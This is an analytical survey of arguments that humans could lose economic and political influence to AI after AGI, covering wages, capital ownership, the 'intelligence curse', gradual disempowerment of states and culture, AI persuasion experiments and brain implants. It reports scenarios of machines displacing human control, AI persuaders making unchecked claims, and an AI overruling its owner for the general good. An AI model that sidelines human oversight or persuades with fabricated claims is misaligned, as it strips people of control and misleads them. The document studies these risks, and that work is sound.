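Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do all economically valuable work, which is the endpoint of the AGI scenarios. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, stress that his predictions concern a world with abundant computing.

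Output in that world becomes the sum of a part proportional to computing power and a part proportional to human labour. A worker's wage approaches the value of what the computing needed to replace her could produce elsewhere. This is the wage ceiling again, but here it need not fall if computing has valuable uses elsewhere. Labour's share of income still goes to zero. Suppose people and computing each contribute half of output, and computing then doubles every year while the number of workers and their pay stay the same. After ten years, workers receive about 0.1% of all income.

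Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" because future growth doesn't depend on it. People doing this supplementary work could keep their jobs and wages but lose the power to stop anything by striking. A strike works because others need what the strikers produce. If everyone in supplementary work walked out, customers would notice, but economic growth would not slow.

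### Hanson's retirees

People also have income from investments, rents and government transfers. Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that these would make most people much better off even as wages collapsed. Mechanize sells automation, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the logic is sound for anyone who owns or receives enough.

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations of human brains, the uploads in Bostrom's scenarios, to arrive before other machines can do every job. They would crowd into a few hot, dense cities, and their economy might double every month. People could not compete with them for work, but shares, patents and land would gain value about as fast as the economy grew. Humans would own most of the Earth outside the cities and live in comfortable retirement, though those without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

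Hanson gives reasons to think emulations would let people keep their property. Societies rarely kill their pensioners and take their savings, and in *Retiring Humans* he says empathy is not the only thing that stops them. If a government robbed one group of owners, all other owners would have cause to worry. Emulations would also retire one day, so they would want retirees' rights to be secure. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) considers the argument much weaker than it looks.

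The comparison with pensioners works best for emulations, because they are so much like people. A machine that never retires has no personal stake in pensions. Pensioners are also numerous, they vote, and the workers who support them include their own children. Emulations that ran a thousand times as fast as people would live through a thousand years of their own history in one calendar year. Few property rights from 1066, roughly a thousand years ago, have survived intact. Hanson regards wars and revolutions among emulations as the main danger to humans. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that the era of emulations might last only a year or two, and that he does not know what would follow.

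Even if the retirement went well, people would mostly be passengers. Hanson thinks they might still choose some abstract, symbolic and high-level policies, but machines would make most of the decisions that require detailed understanding. In another Econlib post, Caplan objects to Hanson's talk of robots "dominating the world", since in plain English Hanson predicts a great life for biological humans. Caplan is right about the living standards, but people can live well and still have no say. Many pensioners already own part of hundreds of companies through their funds and could not name the chief executive of any of them.

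### Who the owners would be

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask how much of this wealth most people would have. They argue that wages have so far limited the inequality that comes from accumulating capital. A hammer is useful only with someone to swing it, so as the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and the people who can swing one earn more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this, at least for the United States. But once capital, such as robots, can replace labour, owners can keep accumulating it without driving down their own returns, and nearly all income goes to them.

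Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%, so an average household in the top group owns about 2,700 times as much as one in the bottom half. Many poorer families have most of their wealth in a cheap house, which does not become more productive when robots do.

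Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Wealth would end up with people who start out richest, save most and take the right amount of risk. Their main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital. Countries would have to coordinate it, because robot factories could go almost anywhere and fast growth would make it easier to move them. An investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to hold twice as much there as at home if capital earns 5% a year, but one year is enough if it earns 100%.

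In that case, a few owners would rule rather than machines. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also considers a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. They want enough people to have enough of this destructive power to demand a say, but no one to have enough to cripple the world. It is hard to see what form that power would take in practice. A reader commented on the essay that biological weapons endanger people more than they endanger states that run on machines, and that a state facing such threats would have a reason to want fewer people at large.

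In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often depend on unstated assumptions. The most important one here is that the owners will still be people.

### Millidge's case against capital

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human owners would lose their position even if growth were peaceful and the law protected their property. Economic revolutions create new kinds of capital, and the owners of the old kinds often miss them. Index funds would not solve this, because they cover established companies and much of the growth happens in firms too new to be included. Founders also know more than investors about what a new business is worth, so investors will ask some of the best firms for a smaller return than those firms could pay, and the firms will keep the difference.

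If people lost 1% of their share of the world's capital every time the economy doubled, their share would halve after 69 doublings. That would take more than a thousand years if the economy doubled every 15 years, but less than six years at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month. Millidge thinks the loss in each economic generation is usually far greater than 1%. People might still become much richer even as their share shrank.

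The calculation assumes that wealth flows only from people to machines. If a tax returned 0.1% of the machines' share to people each round, the human share would settle at about 9% instead of vanishing. More importantly, the calculation assumes that machines can keep what they earn. Paul Christiano, in an older essay on machine intelligence and capital, points out that machines, unlike people, can belong to whoever produced them. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about founders. Founders today break up old fortunes by making new ones, but a machine founder would be part of somebody's fortune.

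The two sides disagree less about economics than about whether machines will be property or owners. Millidge concedes there is little commercial reason to build agents that work for themselves. He expects them to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies that give their systems a little more autonomy each year. If regulators kept such agents from emerging, most of the leakage he describes would go to other people.

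His last argument would still hold, because it does not depend on machines owning anything. Shareholders already have little control over managers, who know the business better and care about it more than someone with a thousandth of a percent of the shares. Owners would have far less control over machine managers that think faster than they do and work in industries they do not understand. A family could own every share in such a company and receive every dividend, but have no idea what to tell it to do. Millidge therefore expects people to lose practical power long before they lose legal ownership of the assets.

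### Aristocrats and absentee landlords

Millidge's main historical evidence is the European aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled the state. The new factories and railways needed a great deal of capital, so landowners should have been able to stay in power by investing in them. But within one or two centuries they had minor influence at best.

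A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's essay answers that aristocrats were not a single class with one interest. An individual landowner could do well by leasing land to a mine or marrying into a manufacturing family, even if this weakened landowners as a group. The objection explains the aristocracy's decline, but it doesn't offer people much reassurance. The same could easily happen with AI, since each owner would profit from handing more decisions to machines.

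The comparison with British landowners is less exact about who took over. The landowners lost power to manufacturers and then to voters, whose governments taxed large estates. Both groups were people with rights of their own, and the state needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Machines that remained property could not push owners aside in this way. The comparison is more useful for showing that owners can keep their income while losing political power. Some noble families who owned land in central London are still extremely rich, but the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911.

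Owners can keep some control over property they don't manage, as Ireland's absentee landlords did. In the eighteenth century, many owners of Irish estates lived in England and let their land on long leases to middlemen, who sublet it at higher rents and kept the difference. This is the leakage Millidge has in mind. But the landlords still owned the land, and in the nineteenth century many removed the middlemen when the leases ran out. They could do so because courts and police enforced their ownership. Human owners of a machine economy might likewise make no decisions for years and still be able to dismiss its managers, as long as the managers did not also run the courts.

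### The intelligence curse

Most people will never own enough to live on unless a government gives it to them, and Drago and Laine doubt that governments would. They think states and companies look after people because people produce something worth taxing or selling, and because people can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI did the work, the first reason would disappear. A government that lives on oil revenue likewise earns nothing extra by building schools, and countries rich in oil or minerals tend to end up with slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. This tendency is called the "resource curse", and Drago and Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse".

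People would lose influence as customers too. Companies serve those who have money, and if most people had little, companies would turn to governments, other companies and a few very rich individuals, who might want to settle Mars or excavate the ocean floor. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run in loops that involve no human consumers. A basic income would give people some influence over what companies produce, but only in proportion to its size. If their spending were 2% of the total, they could choose their own dinners and holidays, but other buyers would decide how the remaining 98% was spent.

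Oil states have differed in how much their people benefit from the revenue. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource revenues of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine draw on, attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine expect that fear to fade once a government has AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

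Norway did even better. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians decide through elections how the state uses it. They had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before they found oil, which is why Drago and Laine think few countries could copy them. The three countries also show that people can live comfortably without having control. Omanis gained health and schooling but little power over their ruler, whereas Norwegians have both comfort and control.

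In a note added to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine complains that many readers took it to be about inequality between people, when he was at least as worried about human agency and humanity's position as a whole. A generous basic income would address inequality but not these other worries, since whoever pays it could also stop paying.

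Drago and Laine suggest a way to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend this heavily on taxing AI companies, their governments would have less financial reason to care whether citizens could work. Norway's example shows that this need not end democracy. But the Norwegian state still depends on Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts, police and army. A state that also had machines for those jobs would be in a position no oil state has ever been in.

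## How states and cultures could stop depending on people

A state that ran on machines would need its citizens for very little. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this would be dangerous even if no machine ever sought power. They start by asking why institutions serve people at all.

Institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people. Drago and Laine make the same point about taxpayers, workers and customers. Governments also need soldiers and officials, and a religion or a song needs people to pass it on. An institution that treats people badly enough loses what it needs from them. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

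If machines replaced people in these roles, both kinds of influence would weaken. Institutions would lose less by neglecting people, and strikes and boycotts would put less pressure on them. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as addictive products, machines would supply it more efficiently. Because the economy, the state and culture shape one another, people who lost influence over one would find it harder to keep influence over the others.

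Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. The passenger claim is about relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable and may even get richer but no longer influence where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and housing, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop supplying what they need.

History gives the argument some support. South Korea and Taiwan invested in schooling because they needed skilled workers, and both became democracies about two generations later. But being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need from them. Plantation owners depended almost entirely on the people they enslaved, who could neither leave nor refuse to work. Free citizens can withhold their work today, but doing so would achieve little once machines could do the same work.

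### From tax revenue to new laws

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's wages and the spending those wages pay for, and 20% by taxing company profits.

1. Companies replace workers with machines. Wages shrink and profits grow, until wages and the spending they support bring in only 10% of revenue.
2. The government has less to gain from keeping people educated, healthy and content. A month-long general strike would once have cost it at least 80% of a month's revenue, but now costs about 10%.
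3. The government depends on AI companies instead. If one company pays 15% of all taxes and threatens to move abroad, ministers have to listen. The company can also afford lobbyists and advertising.
4. Parliament passes laws the companies want, such as opening professions to machines or taxing machines more lightly than workers.
5. More companies replace their workers, and the chain begins again with people in a weaker position.

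Everyone can still vote throughout. The government could tax the companies and give people the money, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would only move the problem. Citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on its payments, which would give the state power over them.

People who objected would also have fewer ways to resist. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused the coup leaders' order to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Armed machines might obey such an order. If machines also wrote and interpreted the laws, people might need a machine to explain their rights to them.

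The weakest step in this sequence is the one from lobbying to legislation. Lobbyists tend to do best on issues that few voters follow, and many voters would follow mass unemployment. The sequence would be more likely if jobs disappeared slowly, one occupation after another, so that most voters were never angry at the same time.

### Why aligning each AI would not be enough

People could end up with less say in society without anyone asking for that, even if every machine in this chain does exactly what its user wants. An employer might ask for lower costs, a lobbyist for a persuasive briefing and a minister for a cheaper benefits office.

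Suppose each of 100 business owners can gain $3 million by automating, but each firm that automates does $5 million of damage, split equally among all 100 owners. An owner who automates bears only $50,000 of the damage she causes, so she is $2.95 million better off than if she hadn't automated, whatever the others do. But if all 100 automate, each gains $3 million and loses $5 million, leaving everyone $2 million worse off than if nobody had. An AI that faithfully served one owner would still advise her to automate.

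*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies a related problem, in which an assistant that helps one person reduces a bystander's power. The researchers found a way to reduce this harm substantially, but it made the assistant significantly less useful to its user, so customers would have a reason to prefer the version that ignored bystanders.

An AI aligned with humanity as a whole might refuse to help with such a plan. But it would then overrule its owner for the general good, and people would have handed another decision to a machine.

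### Culture and the competition for attention

Kulveit and colleagues also apply evolutionary reasoning to culture. Ideas, habits and works of art spread when people copy them, whether or not they do people any good. Until now the harm has been limited, because an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If machines could create, recommend and respond to culture themselves, an idea could spread without needing to keep human followers alive.

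Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the case is only a hint of a culture that could do without people.

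Companionship may matter more, because AI systems can offer patience and affection at any hour, which few friends can. People may turn to them for company, news and advice. Human culture might then flourish and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, while other people run the states they live in.

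Machines could also search much faster than people can for whatever holds attention. Suppose the appeal of different versions of a video follows a bell curve. The best of ten versions will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each additional version helps less, but a creator who can make only ten would still find it very hard to compete.

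### How well machines persuade

Some machine-made arguments may spread because they persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They released their first results in June 2026 and contacted the participants again in September.

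In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of a control group, which chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders were skilled and had plenty of help. Some were the top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for their research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for coaching, in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

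| Persuader | Number tested | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (six models) | – | about 13 |

The improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell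 when a persuader was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect. A companion that someone talks to every day might keep renewing the effect, but the experiments did not test this. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas most people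 can end the conversation whenever they like.

In all four experiments, people chose what the AI would argue for. When people choose the message, persuasive AI moves influence from some people to others. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this influence may go to rich campaigns, or to AI companies, which can decide what positions their models will defend. Humanity as a whole would lose influence only if nobody chose the message, for instance because machines promoted whatever held attention.

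### Whether society would push back

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published *Why do we need social singularity?*, a detailed critique of gradual accounts. He thinks these accounts treat people as onlookers. He objects that they include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating down in a warm room. Job losses may give AI companies more money for lobbying, but they also lead to strikes, new parties and new laws.

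He describes several ways society could change the course of events. People act on what they believe about AI, just as customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who lose their work may organise against those whose livelihoods depend on AI. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel their freedom is under threat and try to win it back. Countries will also differ. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger worker protection than the United States, and in China the Communist Party controls how companies use AI. He therefore thinks many separate paths are more likely than the global and permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

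Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI disrupts society enough to change how people develop or use AI. This could happen before the technology arrives, so if many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, they might prevent it from coming true. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed slower development after the events of July 2026, which fits this idea but falls well short of a social singularity.

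His historical examples make it very likely that people will resist, but they are much weaker evidence about whether resistance would work once nobody needed the people resisting. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the machines spread anyway. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s did better, since historians think the machines were slow to return in some areas. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on the use of AI, but they won because the studios still needed their scripts.

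*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared long before this critique, but it addresses the objection that people would notice and act. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would have to act through institutions they were already losing control of. Asking the state to protect human culture would give it more power over what people may say, while giving voters more power over the state would make manipulation of voters more damaging. A country that limited AI might also fall behind one that did not.

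This reply shows that resistance could backfire, but not that it always would. Governments have regulated powerful industries before without becoming tyrannies. Jedlička also concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He is probably right that the process would not be smooth. Whether resistance would change the outcome depends a good deal on timing, because a strike against automation has much more force when machines do 20% of the work than when they do 95%.

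### Whether assistants would warn people and voters could turn back

AI systems that really served their users would presumably warn those who were losing influence. An honest assistant could tell its user that a new law would weaken her position, or that she had relied on its help for every important decision in the past year. If millions of assistants gave such warnings, people would be unlikely to lose control without noticing.

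This is a good objection to the idea that people would drift into disempowerment unawares. It is weaker when people can see the problem but cannot solve it alone. In the example of the 100 business owners, an honest assistant would explain that everyone will be worse off if they all automate, but it would also have to tell its user that she gains by automating. It could add that a binding agreement not to automate would save each owner $2 million, and the owners' assistants could negotiate one. Assistants might therefore help people cooperate as well as compete, though an agreement among 100 owners is much easier to reach than one among rival countries.

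Companies would also have to want to sell assistants that give unwelcome warnings. Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that could weaken their judgment, and Sharma and colleagues add that people may get used to an assistant gradually and not notice what they are losing until they depend on it. They suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as friends do, and that researchers could publish comparisons of how well different models support their users' independence, which may well help. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two are not independent sources of concern.

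Another objection is that people would still have the legal right to vote. They could elect a government that taxed machines, reserved certain jobs for people or switched some systems off. Votes count whether or not voters are useful. Hanson's example of pensioners supports this, since many democracies treat them generously although they pay less tax than workers. This is perhaps the best evidence against the claim that institutions look after only those they need.

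Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but no longer give citizens much influence. Politicians might ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Citizens might understand too little to object, and a government that could prevent unrest would have less to fear from ignoring them. The example of pensioners is also weaker if the officials who pay them are machines, which will never need a pension themselves.

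The reply does not show that voters would lose, because much depends on whom the machines obey. Officials sometimes delay or weaken an elected government's decisions, so machines that faithfully carried out lawful orders could give voters more control than they have now. But if the machines obeyed only the president, the next election could become irrelevant. Voters can still reverse the shift to machines as long as a new government's orders take effect and the country can afford to carry them out. Doing so would become more expensive each year as more of the economy came to depend on machines.

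### Collapse, neglect and how to tell the accounts apart

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already described a gradual route to disaster, but with a different ending. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to great harm.

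In her scenario, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with. The scenario is a thought experiment and gives no probabilities. It also ends differently from the passenger claim, because the civilisation that people no longer steer breaks down, whereas in relative disempowerment it keeps running very well.

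Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, groups the two accounts together as gradual loss of control and compares them to the crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. The crash took minutes, although automated trading had taken years to spread. Prices rebounded in less than half an hour, so the episode also shows that an automated system can recover from a failure.

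A third explanation is short-sighted government. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026), Sahoo defines policy myopia as the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. AI systems that rank information by how much attention it gets would make this worse. Governments would move experts from prevention to emergencies, lose the ability to plan, and hand more decisions to AI systems because people seemed too slow. Those systems would keep pursuing the values of the time when developers built them, and nobody would have the skill to update them.

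Sahoo models the decline with an equation for human capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to challenge and change what machines recommend:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

In Sahoo's simulation, people who delegate everything and never practice lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year and pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. At other assumed rates of loss, this takes 8 to 50 years. Capacity declines in every case, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the result is robust. However, the decline is inevitable because the equation doesn't allow capacity to recover. If training restored 5 points a year on a scale that started at 100, capacity would level off at about 29 instead of falling to zero. Whether people could still regain control at that level would depend on where the point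 of no return lay, which nobody knows.

Sahoo's historical evidence is also weak. By his count, inflation-adjusted American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. AI had little to do with federal budgets in those years, so the figures can at most show that governments neglect prevention even without AI. The paper also describes the 2007 amount as about 86% of all federal spending, which cannot be right because the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year.

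These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Account | What it predicts as AI spreads | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Growth and public services hold up, but laws reflect public opinion less, especially where the state relies least on wages | Laws reflect public opinion as well as before, even where machines provide most of the revenue |
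| Kasirzadeh | Shocks spread further and societies take longer to recover | Recovery stays as fast or gets faster |
| Sahoo | Prevention agencies lose experts in each crisis and do not replace them, and officials challenge AI advice less often | Agencies rebuild their staff in quiet years |
| Jedlička | Organised resistance grows and changes laws, and countries take different paths | AI spreads at a similar pace everywhere and meets little lasting opposition |

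The aftermath of a serious AI failure, such as a week-long breakdown of a country's payment system, would be especially informative. If Kasirzadeh is right, the country would be more fragile afterwards. On Sahoo's account, the government would spend heavily on relief and little on preventing the next failure. Jedlička would expect a backlash strong enough to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues would expect machines to restore payments quickly and people to have little say in how the new system worked.

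## Whether augmentation would let people keep up

Accounts of gradual disempowerment usually assume that machines improve while human minds stay as they are. If people could raise their own abilities as fast as machines improved, they could still understand the companies and laws they were supposed to direct.

Vinge proposed augmenting human intelligence in 1993, calling it "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems, and engineers could build on it without first working out everything it does. He believed amplification had already begun, since someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted to go further, with decision software that both advises its users and takes guidance from them,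 chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and direct links to the brain.

Vinge had hoped that augmentation would be the safer route, but he came to doubt it. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has made people treat competition as deadly, and that a machine designed from scratch might be kinder. Augmentation could therefore keep some humans in control while leaving most as passengers.

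### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from, and a laboratory can score each one for genetic variants that tend to go with higher intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much such a choice could achieve. Their estimate fits a simple formula:

gain in IQ points = lead of the best embryo × 7.5 × accuracy of the score

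The lead is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a group is above the group's average. The 7.5 IQ points is Shulman and Bostrom's figure for the standard deviation of the genetic differences between siblings. They assumed a perfect score, with an accuracy of 1. The last column of the table shows what a much weaker score would achieve.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with an accuracy of 0.3 |
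|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.3 |

Real scores are closer to the last column. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing embryos with the scores of the time would produce an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that an American start-up was ranking embryos for couples and claimed a gain of more than six points. Nobody can check that claim yet because the children are still too young.

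The time embryo selection takes is a bigger problem than the size of its gains. A child born in 2028 will not turn 25 until 2053. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five generations of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points, but that would take more than a century if each generation had to grow up before having children. Laboratories could shorten the wait by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of each generation of embryos. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown this way, but nobody has done it with people. Even a very good single round of selection would produce people about as clever as some who are alive today, and those people are not keeping up with machines.

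### Brain implants in late 2026

A brain implant could change an adult's abilities within weeks. The best-known developer is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. A robot inserts the implant's flexible threads into the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the activity they record into commands for a computer.

Neuralink gave its first patient a brain implant in January 2024. It announced 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 that November, when it also said that the American regulator, the FDA, had approved a pivotal trial called LINK. Companies use pivotal trials to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the FDA has approved the trial but not the implant. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end. People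 with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible.

The trials are for people with severe disabilities, who have a lot to gain from the operation. Healthy people would need more evidence that it is safe. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company says it has recorded no serious side effects from the device. But even if none of 21 people has a serious side effect, the true risk could be as high as about 13%.

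Neuralink measures its implant's performance in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In October 2026 a participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company's previous record was 10.39, and it says an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10. These are Neuralink's own figures, and other laboratories use different tests. Typing with a brain implant is still slower than typing by hand. Neuralink reports up to 40 words per minute. The faster of two participants in a separate study reached 22, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

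In 2024 Musk predicted rates of 100 or 1,000 bits a second in the years to come and perhaps a million within five years, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. To get from 11.32 bits a second to a million by 2029, the rate would have to double about every two months, whereas the last improvement was 9%.

These results can let a paralysed person work or talk to family again, but they restore roughly the control other people already have. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant who used his implant to instruct the AI agent Grok. The agent still did the work, so he had as much control over it as someone who types the same request.

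### Ten bits a second

Musk says people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow to convey their thoughts. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that finger speed is not the limit. A fast typist produces about 10 characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second.

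Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving to see whether people think faster when finger movements don't limit them. Competitors study the cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube can be in about 43 quintillion positions, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder memorised the position in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Rates for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The senses collect about a billion bits a second, and nobody knows why so little of this reaches behaviour.

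Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second no matter how many electrodes it had, so he might as well use a telephone. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits a second is consistent with this but isn't strong confirmation, because a test of how fast people can hit targets with a cursor would not reveal any faster stream of thought.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, though he accepts it for conscious tasks. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the limit at somewhat under 50 bits a second. He runs Paradromics, which makes implants, so he has a reason to prefer a higher number, but even his figure is tiny by computer standards.

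Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves open the possibility that people have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings, since all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. But Jiang thinks reading such a stream would not be enough. The brain prepares many words that a person decides not to say, so the person would still have to choose which decoded thoughts to send, and that choice takes attention. Better electrodes would bring real gains at first, then smaller and smaller ones.

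A low output rate may matter less than it seems, because stating a choice takes very little information. Ten bits are enough to pick one of about 1,000 plans, so a person could do it in a second. Knowing which plan to pick is harder. If each plan ran to 500 pages, reading one at 40 bits a second would take about ten hours, and reading them all would take about five years of full-time work. An implant that only sped up output would shorten the whole process by less than a second. People who wanted to avoid the reading would have to rely on a machine's summary, which would give the machine agenda control.

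### Sutskever's part-AI people

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that people could become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++", though he said he did not like this solution. They would then understand whatever the AI understood. He offered this as an answer to a future in which everyone has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report, and they tell it to keep up the good work. Sutskever said that such a person is "no longer a participant" and called this a precarious position.

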